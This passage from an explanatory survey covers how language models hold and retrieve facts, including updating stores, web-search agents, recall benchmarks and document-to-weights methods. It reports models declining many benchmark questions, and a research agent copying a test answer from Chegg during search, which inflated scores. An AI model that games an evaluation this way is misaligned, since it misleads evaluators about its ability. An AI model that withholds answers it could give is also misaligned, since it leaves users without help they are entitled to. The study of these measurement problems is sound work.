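The clue as a whole has no single source, so it is better to ask where each part came from and what would have changed if a particular passage had been missing.

### Updating a fact

The Wikipedia swap shows that people can update many of a system's answers without retraining it, but they have to find all of the outdated text.

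If they correct one passage but several others still contain the old fact, the model may still give the old answer, just as readers gave false answers when most of their passages contained them. The results from Ahmed and colleagues make this more worrying, because an outdated passage can cause the model to give a wrong answer where it would have been right without retrieval. An update to the store should therefore remove or mark the old text as well as add the new.

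Adding dates to the documents helps only a little. When Ahmed and colleagues kept an old recommendation the same and changed only the date of the question, models barely adjusted their answers. When the prompt stated when the recommendation had stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched from the old answer to the current one in all 50 cases, and the larger Llama model in 47. Ranking newer documents higher reduced the number of spoiled answers by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points when the dates were accurate. Recording when each statement expires is safer, because a new document isn't always right and an old one may still apply.

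Passages may work least well for facts that change often, which are the ones that most need updating. Augenstein's group found that models were less likely to follow a passage about a changeable fact than one about a fact that never changes, though this may not hold for current models. Jeripity Venkata found no link between a model's resistance to a passage and how often people had edited the subject's Wikidata entry, but most of those questions concerned stable facts, such as who directed a film.

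### Deleting a source and filtering training data

Deleting a document from the store stops the system from retrieving it but doesn't change the weights. If every article about Hemingway were removed from RAG's store, BART could still complete his titles. Feldman and colleagues could cleanly delete facts about their fictional authors because training had kept those facts out of the weights.

To check whether a deleted fact is still in the weights, one can ask about it without any passages. A single wrong answer doesn't show that the fact is gone, because GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall many stored facts from a plain question. The check should include differently worded questions and some related text that doesn't contain the answer.

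Someone who withdraws a faulty document may want to know which earlier answers depended on it. Citations are an unreliable guide, because a model may cite documents it didn't use and omit ones it did. Running the questions again without the document gives better evidence, though it will miss answers that another passage or the weights could also have supplied.

Filtering the training data has the opposite limitation, because it keeps knowledge out of the weights but not out of the prompt. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered material relevant to biological weapons out of the training data. They found that the resulting models lacked this knowledge but could still use it when given it in context. A developer who wants to keep such a model from giving dangerous answers therefore also has to control what it can retrieve.

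## Do the two categories fit models that search the web?

Many current models can call a search engine while answering a question. The same model may answer one question from its weights and look up the next, so "open-book" and "closed-book" now describe a single run rather than a model. Some recent methods also make the distinction less clear by turning documents into weights after training.

### Searching in several steps

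DPR and REALM search once per question, and if the passages are useless, the reader can't get others. A model with a search tool starts with the question alone. It can answer at once or write a query, and after reading the results it can search again.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, write each step as

$$(\tau_t,a_t)\sim\pi(\cdot\mid H_{t-1})$$

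The history *H*<sub>*t*−1</sub> contains the question and everything the model has written and read so far. The model π uses this history to produce reasoning τ<sub>*t*</sub> and an action *a<sub>t</sub>*, which may be a query, a link to open or the final answer. The result of the action joins the history, and the next step begins. A search returns only links and short snippets, so the model usually has to open a page to read the evidence.

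The facts may come from the web, but every action comes from the weights. One question from Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, asks which of the films written by the creator of the television series *The Sopranos* came out first. The answer is *Grave of the Vampire*. A model might reach it like this:

1. It decides whether to search. If its weights supply a film title with enough confidence, it may answer immediately, and any mistake is then a closed-book mistake.
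2. It words the query. If it recalls that David Chase created the series, it can ask for his film credits. Otherwise it has to look up the creator first.
3. It chooses a page. The snippets may point to an interview, a biography and a filmography, and the model has to guess which one lists all his films.
4. It judges what it has read. A page might describe *Not Fade Away*, from 2012, as Chase's first film as a director. The model has to notice that he could have written films before he directed one.
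5. It decides whether to stop. Once it finds a list that includes *Grave of the Vampire*, from 1972, it can compare the dates and answer.

The title probably comes from the page in the last step, but the weights affected every step of the search. DPR would have to find a useful passage using a single vector made from the original question. A passage about a vampire film from 1972 is unlikely to mention *The Sopranos*, so it might rank low.

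### Training a model to search

Developers can train this behaviour with reinforcement learning, which Ma and Hewitt used to improve recall without search. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied the method to models that can write search queries while reasoning. The reward depended on the final answer, so nobody had to label good queries or the right passages.

Suppose a model attempts the *Sopranos* question four times. In one attempt it searches for Chase's film credits and answers correctly, and in the other three it answers wrongly from memory. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.25. A simple form of the training weights each attempt by its reward minus this average, so the successful attempt gets +0.75 and each of the others gets −0.25. Training then makes everything the model wrote in the successful attempt more probable, including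 the decision to search and the words of the query. If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

REALM's training similarly raises the score of a passage that helps more than the average retrieved passage. But REALM computes its own retrieval scores and can adjust them directly. A model that uses an outside search engine can't change how the engine ranks pages, so it has to learn to write better queries.

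*Search-R1* leaves the retrieved text out of the loss, because the model didn't write it. Zhao and colleagues did the same with the values their fact database returned.

A drawback of rewarding only the final answer is that a model earns the same reward whether it finds the answer on a page or guesses it and then looks for confirmation.

### How much of a search comes from memory?

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that models that search the web rely heavily on what they already know. The paper tested models without any tools on BrowseComp, a set of questions that call for long web searches. It counted a question as answered if any of four attempts was right. MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions without tools and 73.0% with search. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 20.4% without tools and 69.8% with search. The two models scored almost the same with search, although MiniMax M2.5 answered more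 than twice as many questions from memory.

The researchers also traced where the key information in each query first appeared. For every model, more than half of the queries drew it from the model's own reasoning rather than from a retrieved document, and the share exceeded 60% late in the search. When a search returned a document that supported the answer, the models used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

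A model can save a search by writing a query from memory, as when it recalls David Chase's name. Relying on memory becomes a problem when the first guess is wrong and the model keeps searching for evidence to support it.

In another test, the researchers removed every document that supported the right answer and left only irrelevant or misleading ones. Six models averaged 6.2%, down from 26.1% without search. *LiveBrowseComp* interprets this as evidence that models use search mainly to confirm their own guesses. But irrelevant text can also suppress an answer that a model would otherwise give, as the earlier multiple-choice tests of GPT-4o and Llama showed, so either cause or both could explain the drop.

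To reduce the role of memory, the researchers wrote 335 questions that depend on little-known facts from the previous 90 days. Every model scored below 2% without tools, and scores with search were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp. People needed about the same effort for both sets, so the new questions don't seem inherently harder. What the models had stored in their weights had evidently contributed a good deal to their BrowseComp scores.

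A closed-book run still has a clear meaning for these models, because turning the tools off guarantees that no outside text reaches them. An open-book score is harder to interpret because it combines what the model remembers, how well it searches and how well it reads.

### Separate tests for recall and search

Evaluators still divide their tests into closed-book and retrieval-based. One of the main closed-book tests, *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), asks for facts such as the university where David Hibbett took his bachelor's degree (the University of Massachusetts Amherst). Its 1,000 questions come from the 4,326 in OpenAI's SimpleQA. Haas and colleagues removed faulty answers and near-duplicates, including most of 119 similar questions about the founding of Colombian towns, and favoured questions that three leading models had answered wrongly.

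The questions are difficult only for models that answer from memory. Haas and colleagues report near-perfect scores when models can use tools, so they recommend the test only for measuring knowledge stored in a model's weights. Accuracy without tools has also risen, from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro (Google DeepMind, 2025).

Calderon and colleagues found that a low score may reflect failed recall rather than missing facts. A score may also be low because the model declined to answer some questions. Claude Opus 4 was right on 54.1% of the questions it attempted, compared with 40.1% for GPT-4.1. But it attempted only about a third of them, so it answered 19.2% of the full set correctly, compared with 39.8% for GPT-4.1.

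According to the documentation for Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, a separate run of the same test, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the time when given the plain question, compared with 64% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and only 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 27 August 2026, Epoch AI began telling models that the test was a guessing game with no penalty for errors. Among the models it retested, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%. Sonnet's frequent declining probably helps explain why Feldman and colleagues' small model with a fact store scored above it on the public leaderboard.

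Google's FACTS suite, released in December 2025, tests recall and search separately. For the recall test, Cheng and colleagues started with questions that reflect many users' interests and have answers in Wikipedia. They kept the questions that none of five strong open-weight models could answer without tools, and 2,104 remained after human checks. The search test has 1,884 questions, and every model uses the same search engine. Many of these questions require several facts. For example, a question might ask where Yoko Ono's spouse was born instead of where John Lennon was born.

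The table gives accuracy in percent for five of the models.

| Model | Recall test, no tools | Search test | Average number of searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 83.8 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2 | 63.9 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 77.7 | 4.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.7 | 60.0 | 3.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6 | 73.2 | 4.0 |

The second score is less than a point higher than the first for Gemini 2.5 Pro and almost 43 points higher for Claude 4.5 Opus. These differences can't be attributed to search alone, because the two tests use different questions and a different model grades the answers in each.

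The subtraction is even less meaningful because Cheng and colleagues removed from the search test every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash had answered correctly without searching. Its closed-book score on the remaining questions should therefore be close to zero. Search must then account for nearly all of its 60.0%, but subtracting the published scores gives only 29.3 points. Measuring the benefit properly requires testing the model on the same questions with and without search, as in the BrowseComp experiment.

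Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026) gives more recent scores for factual recall in areas such as law, health and business. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 66%. The test also has a net score, which rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones but not refusals. Gemini 4 Carbon leads on that score with 54, compared with 48 for Opus 5.5 and 46 for Fable 5.1.

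Again, the rankings differ because some models guess more often than others. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable 5.1 answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon gave wrong answers to only 11% of the questions it didn't get right. Together with its net score, this implies that it answered about 59% of all the questions correctly and fewer than 5% wrongly. It recalled fewer facts than Fable 5.1 but was much better at avoiding wrong answers.

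### When the test answers are on the web

Another problem is that models that search may find public test questions and their answers online. Wang and colleagues looked for such cases in six collections of medical questions. They mainly studied Tongyi Deep Research, an open model built for long searches, because they could inspect every query and page it used. In one case, it found the answer on the study website Chegg, abandoned its own reasoning and gave the site's answer.

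On MedMCQA, an older collection of medical exam questions, the model came across the answers to 507 of 2,089 questions, nearly a quarter, while searching the web. It answered about 97.5% of those questions correctly. On the whole collection, it scored 87.3% with web search and 72.5% without it, so some of the apparent benefit of search probably came from pages that contained the test answers.

Wang and colleagues estimate that the problem inflates scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. This estimate is weak because it appears to compare the model's 24.8% on all 149 questions with its 20.8% on the 77 whose search results contained no suspicious link, and those 77 may have been harder. The researchers found exposed answers for only three of the 149 questions, which could directly account for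 at most about 2 percentage points.

How often a model comes across the answers online also depends on the system. Gemini Deep Research opened pages that contained both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 sampled questions from MedQA, another medical collection. Tongyi Deep Research came across the answers to only 34 of 1,273. If a model has opened such a page, the evaluator can't assume that it worked the answer out, even though it may not have used the page.

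Test questions that duplicated training questions had a similar effect on the closed-book scores of 2020. But a model with search can find the test answers even if they were never in its training data. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping questions private, restricting the search environment and recording every page a model opens. The FACTS suite keeps about half of its questions private. *LiveBrowseComp* relies on recent facts, but its questions are now public too, so their answers may eventually appear in search results or training data.

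### Turning a document into weights

Developers can also move a document's facts into the weights after training, so that the model no longer needs the text when it answers. Ordinary fine-tuning can do this, but every new document requires another round of training. Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Encode Once, Answer Many*, instead trained a separate network, called CLIK, that reads a document once and produces a small set of extra weights. If a layer of the original model computes **W***x*, the adapted layer computes

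$$Wx+\frac{\alpha}{r}BAx$$

The original weights *W* stay the same for all documents. For each document, CLIK produces two narrow matrices, *A* and *B*, which together form an adapter. The constant α controls the strength of the change, and *r*, here 16, is the width of the matrices.

Zhong and colleagues trained CLIK using two copies of the same 4-billion-weight Qwen model. One copy received a question and the document, and the other received only the question and CLIK's adapter. Training adjusted CLIK until the second copy's word probabilities resembled those of the first.

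The table compares CLIK with Doc-to-LoRA, an earlier adapter generator that Zhong and colleagues retrained on their own data. The first two columns give F1, which measures word overlap between an answer and the reference answer. The third column uses documents about invented people and places. The last column shows how often the model followed a document that contradicted a well-known fact. All figures are percentages.

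| What the model receives with the question | SQuAD, F1 | HotpotQA, F1 | Invented facts, correct | Contradictions, followed document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document text | 71.1 | 65.2 | 91.4 | 84.7 |
| CLIK adapter | 46.3 | 28.7 | 67.4 | 56.1 |
| Doc-to-LoRA adapter | 29.6 | 15.3 | 44.9 | 37.9 |
| Nothing | 15.1 | 20.7 | 1.3 | 0.0 |

The CLIK adapter provided a little over half of the improvement that the text did on SQuAD, but less than a fifth on HotpotQA's multi-article questions.

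F1 exaggerates some of these differences because it penalises extra words, and both adapters made the model's answers wordier, especially Doc-to-LoRA. On SQuAD, answers contained 79.1% of the reference words with Doc-to-LoRA and 81.7% with CLIK, compared with 89.6% when the model had the text. The invented facts are a better test of whether the document's content reached the weights, since the model could hardly have known them beforehand. On these, CLIK still did clearly better than Doc-to-LoRA, but clearly worse than giving the model the text.

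A model with a CLIK adapter answers without seeing any text, so it is closed-book by the 2020 definition. But its new facts have a known source, unlike the facts in T5's weights. If someone corrects the document, CLIK can produce a new adapter in less than half a second, and removing the adapter restores the original model. The knowledge can therefore be replaced, as in a text store, but people can't read it or edit individual lines.

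The system also still has to find the right document. With an adapter made from an unrelated passage, the model got 17.5% correct, compared with 18.4% with no adapter. For a large collection, a retriever would therefore have to choose an adapter instead of a passage. Each adapter takes up about 40 megabytes, so storing one for each of DPR's 21 million passages would require almost 900 terabytes. A reduced version of about 3 megabytes scored 44.2 on SQuAD.

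### Retrieval only during training

Han, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Lookups to Lessons*, describe ResMem, which stores knowledge from a whole collection in one additional network. A frozen Mistral model with 7 billion weights first reads Wikipedia text together with related passages that BM25 has retrieved, and the researchers record its predictions for each next token. They then train a memory network of 1.5 billion weights to correct the same model's predictions when it doesn't have the passages. At answer time, the system adds the memory's scores to the model's:

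$$z_{\text{final}}=z_{\text{model}}+\gamma\,z_{\text{memory}}$$

Each *z* is a list of raw scores for the possible next tokens, and γ sets how strongly the memory affects them. The system doesn't search or read any passages.

Across five question-answering datasets, the memory raised average F1 from 32.83 to 34.48. In a separate count of exact matches, it corrected 704 wrong answers but made 381 right ones wrong, a net gain of 323 among 38,627 questions. An earlier kind of memory, trained to imitate nearest-neighbour lookups like those of the kNN-LM, corrected 633 wrong answers and made 482 right ones wrong.

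Looking up passages with BM25 did worse than ResMem on most of these questions. Averaged over Natural Questions, WebQuestions and TriviaQA, BM25 lowered F1 from 38.5 to 31.9, while ResMem raised it to 39.7. But the BM25 setup was probably a weak baseline, because the similar-sized LLaMA model that Ram and colleagues tested gained far more from DPR's passages. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the memory can replace good retrieval.

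ResMem is closed-book when it answers, even though it learned from retrieved text. Setting γ to zero switches off the whole memory and shows what it contributed. But the memory stores what it learned from all the articles in the same weights, so it has no separate entry for each article that someone could check, correct or delete.
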